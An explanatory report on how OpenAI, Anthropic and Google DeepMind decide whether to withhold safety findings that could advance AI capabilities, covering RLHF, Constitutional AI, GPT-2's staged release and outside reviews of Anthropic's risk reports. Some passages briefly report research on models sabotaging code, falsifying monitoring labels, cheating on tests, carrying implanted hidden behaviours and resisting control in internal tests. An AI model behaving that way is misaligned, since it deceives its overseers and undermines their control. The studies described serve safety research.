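# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say about withholding safety findings that could advance AI capabilities

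## What labs withhold and the reasons they give

Companies that build advanced AI models also study how those models can go wrong and how to prevent it. They publish much of this safety research, but not all. A recurring problem is that safety results can also help readers build more powerful models or show rivals how fast a company is moving.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research lab and makes the Gemini models.

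Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why safety work and capability work are hard to separate. Some safety methods only work on large models, and some of the worst dangers may only appear in systems close to human ability, so the company thinks safety researchers need access to the most capable models of the day (the "frontier"). Anthropic cites this need as a major reason it exists. It also concedes that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could speed the deployment of dangerous technology.

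### Findings that serve both purposes

A *capability-relevant safety finding* is a result from a lab's safety work that would also help others build more capable AI or reveal how capable the lab's own systems are.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a method that can make a model both more honest and more useful. A language model fresh from its first stage of training is good at continuing text and unreliable at answering questions. In RLHF, people compare answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. If the raters favour honest, helpful answers, the model shifts towards giving them. (If a misleading answer fools the raters, the model learns from that too.)

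RLHF also makes models much better products, and safety researchers have long argued over whether it was really safety research. Anthropic holds that it was, partly because later safety methods built on it, and partly because developers will invest more in safety if it makes their models more valuable. But competitors would also want to learn about a safety method that makes models more valuable.

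The other example is a measurement of how much AI speeds up a lab's own research. Labs try to estimate this because a lab whose AI does most of the research might advance faster than people can check the results. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews the labs' risk reports, released such an estimate for Anthropic. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described it as showing that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports more narrowly that most of the METR staff involved judged this likely for progress on well-specified tasks. A rival could use that number to judge how fast it must move to compete, though nobody could build a better model from the number alone.

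In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that researchers disclose the evidence for a safety claim without disclosing the capability behind it, much as drug companies publish trial protocols and adverse events but not how they synthesise the drug. This could work for something like RLHF, where a lab can report how the trained model behaved without publishing the training method. It works less well for the speed-up estimate, because the evidence is itself the sensitive part.

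### Four ways to withhold a finding

A lab can keep a finding from the public in four ways, which differ in how much trace they leave.

- **Omitting details.** The lab publishes a result without the information that a reader would need to reproduce or check it, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it described GPT-4 without giving its size or training method. A specialist will notice the gap, though others may not.
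- **Delaying a paper.** The lab holds finished work for a time and then publishes it. Unless someone gives the date when the work was done, the delay is invisible.
- **Redacting a document.** The lab removes passages and publishes the rest, usually with a mark where the text was.
- **Never publishing.** Outsiders see nothing at all.

Many of the documents at issue are system cards, which labs publish alongside new models to describe the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Some cards include figures on AI research itself. *wunan's shortform* relays a discussion of an Anthropic card in which heavy users of AI reported a median twofold speed-up in their own work and a mean above threefold. Participants in the discussion suspected these numbers were inflated. A risk report is more general and sets out a lab's argument about how much danger its models pose.

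Some withholding is normal research practice. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) divides publication into several decisions and notes that researchers often don't default to the most open option in each. Navaie checked ten papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and found that only one met his standard for transparency and disclosure. The sample is very small, and only one person coded it. Still, a missing detail in a lab's safety paper is weak evidence of a deliberate policy unless the lab has said it omitted the detail on purpose.

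Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions and a logged rationale, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even with delayed release, researchers would still announce immediately that the material exists and why they are withholding it.

Withholding safety findings is separate from keeping a *model* unreleased, which was in dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people wanted future frontier models to stay inside the companies, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.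 OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed for more security work.

Releasing a model and publishing research about it are separate decisions. A lab can publish what it learned with a model it hasn't released. In an example from Mills, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude. A lab can also sell a model without disclosing how it works, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The two decisions are connected in one way, because outsiders cannot repeat a safety test on a model they cannot use.

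### Acceleration, misuse and competition

The *acceleration reason* is the claim that publishing would speed up AI progress, at rival labs or in general. Anthropic gave this reason in 2023 for generally not publishing its pure capabilities research, one of its three categories of work. Publication might speed up progress because rivals can copy a method or react to a test result. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper led by Google DeepMind, warned that pre-launch results could alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush their own. It added that dangerous abilities often go along with general ability, so a developer that reads a rival's results might discover it is behind and cut corners on safety to catch up.

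The *misuse reason* is the claim that publishing would help people do harm, for example with weapons or hacking. The same paper notes that the results of a dangerous-capability test could themselves demonstrate a new offensive technique. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already raised the question of whether researchers should delay some findings, or not publish them at all, for security reasons.

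The *competition reason* is the claim that the lab would lose its commercial advantage by publishing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2018 that researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

A lab's later conduct can help show which of these reasons is behind its secrecy. If the worry is misuse, secrecy should end when the danger does. Once a software maker has patched a flaw, for instance, a lab has much less reason to hide how its model found it. Navaie proposes that a committee with at least one outside member sign each restriction, describe who could misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. Without a procedure like this, he warns, the exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity".

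If a lab withholds findings because it worries about competition, it should have little reason to keep them secret once rivals have caught up, and little objection to publishing results with no commercial value.

The acceleration reason is more demanding, because it should also apply to the lab's own safety papers. If a lab shelves a capabilities paper to avoid speeding up the field, then publishes an alignment method that improves everyone's models just as much, it has not obviously slowed the field down. The lab may have a good answer, that the safety benefit is worth the acceleration. But if it weighs the two, we would expect some safety papers to be delayed, trimmed or withheld.

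These predictions are less clear-cut than they look, because the acceleration reason also weakens when rivals catch up and there is little left to accelerate. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. A lab guarding an advantage might also relax at that point, but it is unlikely to have kept the product off the market until then. Conduct that costs the lab money, such as holding back a product or an impressive demonstration along with the paper, is therefore better evidence of its motive.

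Labs also give more than one reason at a time. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information must stay private because it could be useful to malicious actors or because it "is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Three weeks later, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described its redactions to that assessment as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would remove the same paragraph on training whether it was worried about the pace of AI or about its market share. A lab that has given two reasons for withholding information can also keep withholding it after one of them no longer applies.

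The premise that rivals read what labs publish has decent support. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, reports that researchers at AI companies study other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that private exchange between competitors is so difficult, socially and legally, that they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. But she sees this as a reason to publish rather than withhold. These readers are often looking for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, and she complains that the documents seldom give enough detail to provide it. Publishing less therefore also slows the spread of safety practices. Whether withholding a finding slows capabilities more than safety probably depends on the finding, and a general concern about acceleration doesn't settle the question.

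### Checking a reason against the record

Outsiders can't read withheld work, but they have some indirect ways of testing the reason a lab gave for withholding it.

The simplest way to check a lab's stated reason for withholding a finding is to wait until the lab publishes it, then look at what, if anything, changed in between, such as a fix, a rival's release or a new law. But labs choose what to release late, so the cases that can be checked this way may be the ones least embarrassing to them.

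Outside reviewers can compare what a lab knows with what it publishes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe), Anthropic gave it drafts with and without the redactions. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public did not.

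Such a reader can judge whether the public wording fairly represents the private evidence. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's published risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished text, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Both texts can be accurate, but they leave quite different impressions. Seeing the private version also allowed METR to disagree publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

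How useful this check is depends on the reviewer's terms. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

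Reviewers do not always assess the decision to withhold evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions on which the company wanted comment, but it relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not inspect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. Cotra makes the related point that if reviewers publish a verdict without the evidence, nobody can tell whether they did a good job.

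Staff accounts can reveal decisions that a lab never announced, such as the debate over unreleased models. But the employees who described that debate are anonymous, so readers can't tell how typical they are. People who talk to journalists may also be the ones who lost the internal argument. A staff account is more convincing when it names a particular paper or rule, because the lab can then confirm or deny it.

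Finally, other researchers may find the same thing. Once they publish it, the competition reason for secrecy mostly disappears, as does much of the acceleration reason, so a lab that still withholds its own version needs another explanation. Rediscovery also gives a rough measure of how much time the lab gained through secrecy, though a lab can always claim to have made the finding years earlier. Navaie's safeguards include hash manifests, which would help here. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, and a lab that publishes one today can later prove that the file existed on that date without having revealed its contents.

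None of these methods gives a total, because nobody outside a lab can count the findings it never published. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of its safety research a lab withholds, or compare that share across labs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) lists this among the drawbacks of secrecy, since open publication lets outsiders see which projects a lab is running, which they need to know to hold it accountable. Secrecy also skews comparisons, because a lab that marks and explains its redactions is easier to criticize than one that quietly drops a project. Navaie proposes a public log that records each restriction, the kind of material withheld, the review date and the names of the people who approved it. Outsiders could then at least count the restrictions, provided that the lab entered them all.

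## Anthropic's 2023 rule on publishing safety and capabilities research

Anthropic published its rule on 8 March 2023, in the essay that also explains why it wants to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic divides its research there into three categories:

- *Capabilities* research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, from writing to playing games. Anthropic puts work on more efficient language models here, along with better algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).
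- *Alignment capabilities* research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF belongs here, and so does Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles.
- *Alignment science* checks whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. It includes attempts to provoke bad behaviour and attempts to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model.

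Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research because, it writes, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

The company made no matching promise to publish its alignment work, though readers could easily infer one. A commenter on the essay asked whether some alignment research should stay private too. Co-founder Chris Olah replied that Anthropic doesn't regard any research area as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, and it has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He wouldn't say what the company considers safe, because he thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible. In practice, Anthropic doesn't publish capabilities research by default, and it decides about everything else case by case, using judgements that outsiders can't inspect.

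### Purpose and effect

Anthropic sorts research by its purpose, but its reason for secrecy concerns the effects of publication. The two diverge most in alignment capabilities research.

Anthropic says these techniques are often "economically valuable", although some may be too inefficient to sell or may only become useful as models improve. Elsewhere in the essay, it describes a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. The two early signs it gives are code-writing models that make researchers more productive and Constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback. Anthropic adds that it might prefer slower progress, with the transition spread over centuries. It had published Constitutional AI, which it counted as a small part of the speed-up it was worried about, three months before it announced the rule.

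Besides its arguments about later methods and commercial incentives, Anthropic defends RLHF as safety research on the grounds that more honest and correctable models can help people do alignment research. These arguments are plausible, but they defend how Anthropic classifies RLHF. Someone could accept the classification and still think that Anthropic should have kept its improvements to RLHF private. The argument from incentives is especially awkward, because developers whose models become more valuable also have a reason to build and sell more of them.

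Alignment science can help capability researchers too. The commenter who questioned Olah gave the example of Hyena, a Stanford lab's model design meant to handle much longer texts than standard models while needing less computing power to train. Its developers cited several of Anthropic's results in mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering neural networks) and said they couldn't have done the work without progress in that field. The acknowledgement is weak evidence of how much time the Stanford team saved, but some people who design faster models evidently read interpretability papers for ideas.

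### The RLHF paper

Anthropic's two 2022 papers on alignment training show what kind of research it was willing to publish. Both came out before the written rule, but the company later cited their methods as examples of alignment capabilities research and expressed no regret about publishing them.

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described their version of RLHF in enough detail for another lab to follow:

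1. Crowdworkers chat with a model that offers two responses at each turn, and they pick the more helpful one. In a separate task they try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response. The team collected roughly 160,000 comparisons in total.
2. A *preference model* learns to score responses from these comparisons. If two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{r_B-r_A})$. A lead of one point means about 73%.
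3. The language model then trains on several hundred thousand prompts. Its reward is $r - 0.001 \times D_{KL}$, where $r$ is the preference score and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty stops it from drifting too far, although the team suspected that it was unnecessary.
4. The improved model goes back to the crowdworkers, whose new comparisons train a new preference model and then a new language model. The team did this about once a week for five weeks.

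The training made large models more useful as well as less harmful. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did better on standard language and knowledge tests when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse. RLHF also improved the large models' programming, even though the crowdworkers' conversations contained very little code. Bai and colleagues call these gains modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. They still conclude that their methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models".

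Test scores probably understate the improvements a competitor would care about. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's best model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the questions were fairly easy. RLHF also improved helpfulness and harmlessness far more than building a bigger model did, which would interest any lab short of computing power.

Models that the team trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Models trained to be both helpful and harmless were safer but sometimes tiresome. Early versions recommended professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

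The paper probably didn't speed up the largest labs much. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA had already used human judgements to train large models, and Anthropic's team followed an outline from earlier work on summarization. The team added harmlessness training, the weekly cycle and careful measurements of how results change with model size. In one of these, the preference score rose roughly linearly with the square root of $D_{KL}$. The team suggested that developers might use this relation to estimate, from a small model, how well a large one would do after RLHF. Anyone doing reinforcement learning could use such estimates for planning, so under the 2023 categories the finding could count as capabilities research as easily as safety research.

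Bai and colleagues also argued against secrecy. They released their helpfulness data, promised to release the harmlessness data, and wrote that nobody could convincingly address safety failures while alignment knowledge stayed "siloed within many independent organizations". They feared that safety would suffer if companies came to see alignment as a commercial advantage to protect. They acknowledged that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can also train a harmful one by reversing the sign of the score used in training. Researchers had once accidentally done something similar to GPT-2 through a bug. But in their discussion of broader impacts, they didn't consider whether the paper would accelerate AI development.

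Anthropic held back the first Claude that same spring. The commenter who questioned Olah found this hard to reconcile with publishing the paper, since RLHF and related methods may have accounted for much of Claude's usefulness. One possible explanation is that a public product attracts investment and imitators in a way that a technical paper doesn't. Another is that rivals already had most of the method, while few outsiders had seen a model like Claude.

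### Constitutional AI

Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with judgements by models. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", for the models to apply.

In the first stage, the researchers take a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless, and ask it for something harmful, such as help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model suggests an app. They then ask it to critique its answer and rewrite it, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In the new answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. The researchers do this four times in all, then train a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests so that it stays useful.

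The second stage resembles RLHF. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate model is given one of the principles and a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. Its probabilities for the two options become training labels for a preference model, which is also trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. The team produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way without human labels.

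At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback. They were almost never evasive and tended to explain their objections instead of refusing outright. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer this kind of answer, which favoured the new models in the comparison. Models trained too much became preachy and added boilerplate reassurance to their answers.

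Constitutional AI would appeal to a rival mainly because it costs less than RLHF. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and a developer who wants different behaviour has to collect new ones. With Constitutional AI, the developer can edit the principles and run the process again. Bai and colleagues gave this shorter cycle as one of their motives and expected that the same approach could change a model's tone, style or personality. They released principles, example prompts and model responses. They also warned that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems" and to deploy models that no human has tested thoroughly.

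One omission fits the later rule well. The team mentions in a single sentence that it had improved the underlying pretrained models since the RLHF paper, but it doesn't explain how, though it describes the alignment method down to the number of examples in each training batch. Anthropic could therefore publish safety research while withholding capability work in the same paper, at least where the capability work consisted of better pretraining. It couldn't separate the two within the alignment method itself, because the part that saves labour also makes the model safer.

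### Safety papers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's staff have continued to describe a policy of openness about safety. In podcast interviews, president Daniela Amodei has said the company publishes its safety research, and Olah has said it doesn't want to hoard safety knowledge. In 2024, critics counted only about five safety papers so far that year from a very large safety team.

Anthropic's output of published safety research has grown since then. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists ten items for 2024, 35 for 2025 and 19 for the first seven months of 2026, excluding announcements about hiring and fellowships. The blog includes short research notes as well as full papers, so the rise partly reflects a lower bar for publication. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping safety work private.

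Most of the items from 2025 and 2026 are tests, tools for testing, or findings about how models misbehave. *AuditBench*, for example, is a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that researchers can practise detecting. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying monitoring labels. A rival could use this work to find faults in its own models but would learn little about making them more capable. In the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that the danger from deployed models is "very low but not fully negligible".

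By a rough count, a dozen of the 54 items describe ways to train or modify a model, and some of these would clearly help a competitor. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (June 2025) introduces an algorithm for drawing out skills that a pretrained model already has. Drawing out such skills is close to a definition of capabilities research, although safety researchers want the algorithm for supervising models that know more than their supervisors. *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025) addresses cheating on software tests, a problem that any company selling a coding assistant would want to solve. Developers train the model on examples of cheating but include prompts that ask for it, and the model then doesn't learn to cheat when nobody has asked. *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) teaches a model the content of its specification, the document that describes how it should behave, so that later alignment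 training generalizes better.

The most striking case is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from April 2026. Anthropic built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and refined their approach to the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers, and Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical. In 2023, it had worried about this feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. The agents worked on a safety problem, but a rival could probably use similar agents on other problems, and the result also shows how capable Anthropic's systems are. Anthropic still published it, seven months before citing acceleration as its reason for redacting METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

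Nothing on the list looks like a general recipe for cheaper pretraining or stronger reinforcement learning, so in that respect the record matches the rule. Anthropic does publish some work on pretraining, but the listed examples concern removing dangerous knowledge from a model or confining it to parts that developers can switch off. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, defended the company's silence on other pretraining details in 2024. Replying to *Asks for Anthropic*, a critic's list of requests to the company, he wrote that he had never seen a compelling argument that publishing such information was, on balance, good for safety. (In December 2026 Anthropic did release figures on pretraining loss.)

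Readers can't tell from the published record how often the review that Olah described has stopped or trimmed a safety paper. If it never has, Anthropic's weighing of acceleration risk affects only capabilities research. The list above may lack the alignment methods most useful to rivals if the review has often held work back. A review can also delay papers simply because the few people who know enough to judge them are busy.

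### How much time secrecy buys

The acceleration argument is that publishing a method gives it to rivals sooner than they would have found it themselves. They would then build more capable models sooner, other labs would respond, and safety researchers would have less time to solve problems before those models arrive. On this view, a lab that cares about safety should keep the method private unless publishing it does enough good to make up for the lost time.

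Suppose Anthropic finishes a method in January and rivals would work it out for themselves by May. Keeping the method secret would delay them by at most four months, and by less if they would have needed a few weeks to get a published version working.

The delay's effect depends on the kind of method. If the method gives a one-off improvement worth two months of ordinary progress, withholding it until May keeps rivals two months behind where they would otherwise be, but they then catch up, so little of the delay lasts. If it instead makes their research 10% faster, then in four months without it they permanently lose about twelve days of work, or 10% of the four months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that withholding a single paper rarely delays rivals much. But withholding ten findings a year like the second one would delay them by about four months a year, if the effects simply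 add up.

Secrecy also delays outside safety researchers, perhaps more than it delays rival labs. Anthropic says that methods such as Constitutional AI only work on large models, and small models gave misleading results in the RLHF experiments. A university group without access to large models may therefore be unable to rediscover a method. If a rival lab rediscovers it and also keeps quiet, the group has to wait until somebody publishes. Secrecy could then delay a well-funded competitor by four months and an academic safety team by a year.

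The four-month estimate may be too long or too short. In the discussion of Anthropic's essay, one commenter distinguished tasks with an obvious approach from those that need a clever trick. If the approach is obvious, rivals mostly need to know that it works, which they can learn from a leaked demonstration or a product launch. A clever trick could take them much longer than four months to find, even though hundreds of people might start looking for it once they hear the news. Keeping methods secret therefore delays rivals most when the method is hard to guess, and delays them less once the lab is selling a product that displays the result. Secrecy can also make rivals spend staff time on rediscovery instead of new work, which the calculation leaves out.

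One reply to the acceleration argument doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Anthropic says it wants to "differentially accelerate" safety work, meaning to speed it up more than capabilities. On this view, the absolute pace of AI matters less than whether safety keeps up with it, so a paper that gives rivals twelve extra days of progress is worth publishing if it also gives the whole field a working safety method a year early. RLHF may have been such a method. The 2022 paper argued that aligned models are easier to use and deploy, so developers have little reason to release models without alignment training.

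The reply is reasonable but hard to apply. Nobody has a common unit for comparing a year of safety progress with twelve days of capability progress, and Anthropic hasn't said what ratio it would accept. The answer also depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. If methods like RLHF are nearly sufficient, as in Anthropic's most optimistic scenario, spreading them does a great deal of good. But if they only make models look safe, spreading them mostly helps labs deploy dangerous systems with more confidence. An employee wrote in the same discussion that Anthropic's staff collectively came close to treating the whole range of scenarios as equally likely. One critic objected that this lets the company justify almost any decision by citing whichever scenario suits it.

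The differential-progress reply also applies only to the alignment papers. It is not a reason to publish capabilities research, so Anthropic can consistently accept it and keep the rest of its rule.

### Holding back Claude, and later releases

Anthropic's 2023 approach covered demonstrations of frontier capabilities as well as publication. The company said it aimed to be thoughtful about such demonstrations, and cited its decision to hold back Claude as evidence. It described the gap between Claude and public models at launch only as "smaller", so Claude was probably still somewhat ahead.

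Some commenters gave Anthropic credit for holding back Claude. The company could have launched it before ChatGPT and would probably have gained investment and attention. Others doubted that holding it back had slowed anyone down. One guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a lab can set off a race without releasing a product. Another commenter replied that a secret system speeds up development less than a public launch, even if competitors learn about it, and that OpenAI was responsible for launching ChatGPT.

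The restraint on releases didn't last. Critics point to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and presented as an advance on the frontier. Some say that chief executive Dario Amodei had earlier led people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, to believe that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier with its public models. In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, one critic said the company had silently reneged on a commitment. The list included a request that Anthropic confirm whether its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, had replaced the old policy. Hatfield-Dodds answered several other requests and defended the company's trade-offs in general, but he didn't address this one. Other employees have reportedly said that Anthropic never explicitly committed to avoid pushing the frontier.

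The 2023 essay partly supports those employees. In it, Anthropic promised to be thoughtful about demonstrations and described one past decision about one model, but it didn't promise to stay behind its competitors. The essay doesn't show what Amodei told investors in private.

But the later releases weaken the acceleration reason. A public frontier model shows rivals what is possible, and may push them to hurry in the way Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. Anthropic has relaxed the restraint on releasing models that it described in 2023, which cost it revenue, but kept its restraint on publishing research, which also protects its methods from competitors. We would expect this from a company guarding its commercial position. We would also expect it from one that still worries about acceleration but has concluded that holding back models achieves little when other labs release theirs, and that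 it needs the income to keep doing safety research at the frontier.

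## OpenAI from the GPT-2 delay to the GPT-4 technical report

In its 2018 Charter, five years before Anthropic published its rule, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, and it committed to getting the rest of the field to adopt safety research.

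This was a forecast rather than a rule. OpenAI gave no test for deciding what to withhold and didn't discuss research that serves both safety and capabilities. It also didn't list competition among its reasons for publishing less, though the Charter elsewhere treats competition as a danger. OpenAI feared a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

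### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the forecast on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs on most topics. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was holding the model back because of concerns about misuse. People might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

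OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training code and the dataset. It published a much smaller version, a technical paper and a description of how it had collected the training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less, and said the decision was an experiment and might be wrong.

The announcement mentions acceleration only once. OpenAI wrote that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI progress as a whole, and seems to have meant this as an argument against controls. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, which gave slowing AI progress as its reason for not publishing.

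OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | First version of a follow-up report, a template agreement for sharing models privately |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, a model for detecting GPT-2's writing |

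OpenAI originally reported the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters. The date of the final release comes from Synced (2019). From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions privately with selected partners.

OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sorted potential misusers into three tiers: people with few skills, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. The team monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people in these discussions showed little technical understanding, and the team thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted their interest. If so, OpenAI's own warning probably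 caused some of that interest.

The researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but they couldn't observe the best-funded groups in the same way. As a result, they had the best evidence about the people least able to do serious damage.

Other findings were less reassuring. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

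OpenAI justified releasing the full model by arguing that continued secrecy would achieve little, though it hadn't shown that GPT-2 was harmless. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the largest version already public. The previous increase in size had raised the score from 6.07 to 6.72. Skilled people could also build such a model without OpenAI's help. By August, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a model as large as the full version. By November, others had released larger ones. OpenAI's secrecy therefore kept a model of this size from the public for between six and nine months.

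Concern about misuse explains this record fairly well. OpenAI ended the secrecy once it had little effect, and it published its research on misuse and detection, as the Charter had suggested it would. It also released the detector, although it recognized that this would help people evade detection. Competition explains less, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 and gave the finished model away. By November, though, the model was no longer ahead of its rivals, so a company protecting its lead would also have had little reason to withhold it.

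Critics questioned the publicity more than the caution. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted a staged release for the institute's own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and somebody had to create the first ones. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls the concern about GPT-2 "misplaced" but still credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them.

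### Two reasons in one sentence

OpenAI published most of the details of how it built GPT-2 but withheld the model itself. In March 2023, it began selling access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models. Its engineers trained it to predict text from public and licensed sources and then refined it with RLHF. OpenAI gave no further details, and it attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models like GPT-4. The omissions were:

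- the architecture, including the number of parameters
- the hardware
- the amount of computing power used in training
- how the company built the dataset
- the training method
- anything "similar"

This sentence cannot show which reason led OpenAI to withhold the details. OpenAI might have withheld them for competitive reasons alone and noticed that safety also supported doing so. Safety alone might have been enough, or OpenAI might have needed both reasons. To tell these cases apart, readers would need a detail that only one of the reasons supported withholding, but OpenAI applied both reasons to the whole list.

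"Safety implications" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to misuse or to acceleration. Misuse fits this list poorly. Knowing the parameter count wouldn't help anyone write phishing emails, and only an organization with thousands of specialized chips could have used a full training recipe. In 2023 that mostly meant rival labs and perhaps a few governments. Spammers and fraudsters, the main concern with GPT-2, could pay for access to GPT-4, although OpenAI monitored its customers and had trained the model to refuse many requests. Acceleration fits much better, since these details would have helped another lab catch up, although they would also have helped it catch up commercially.

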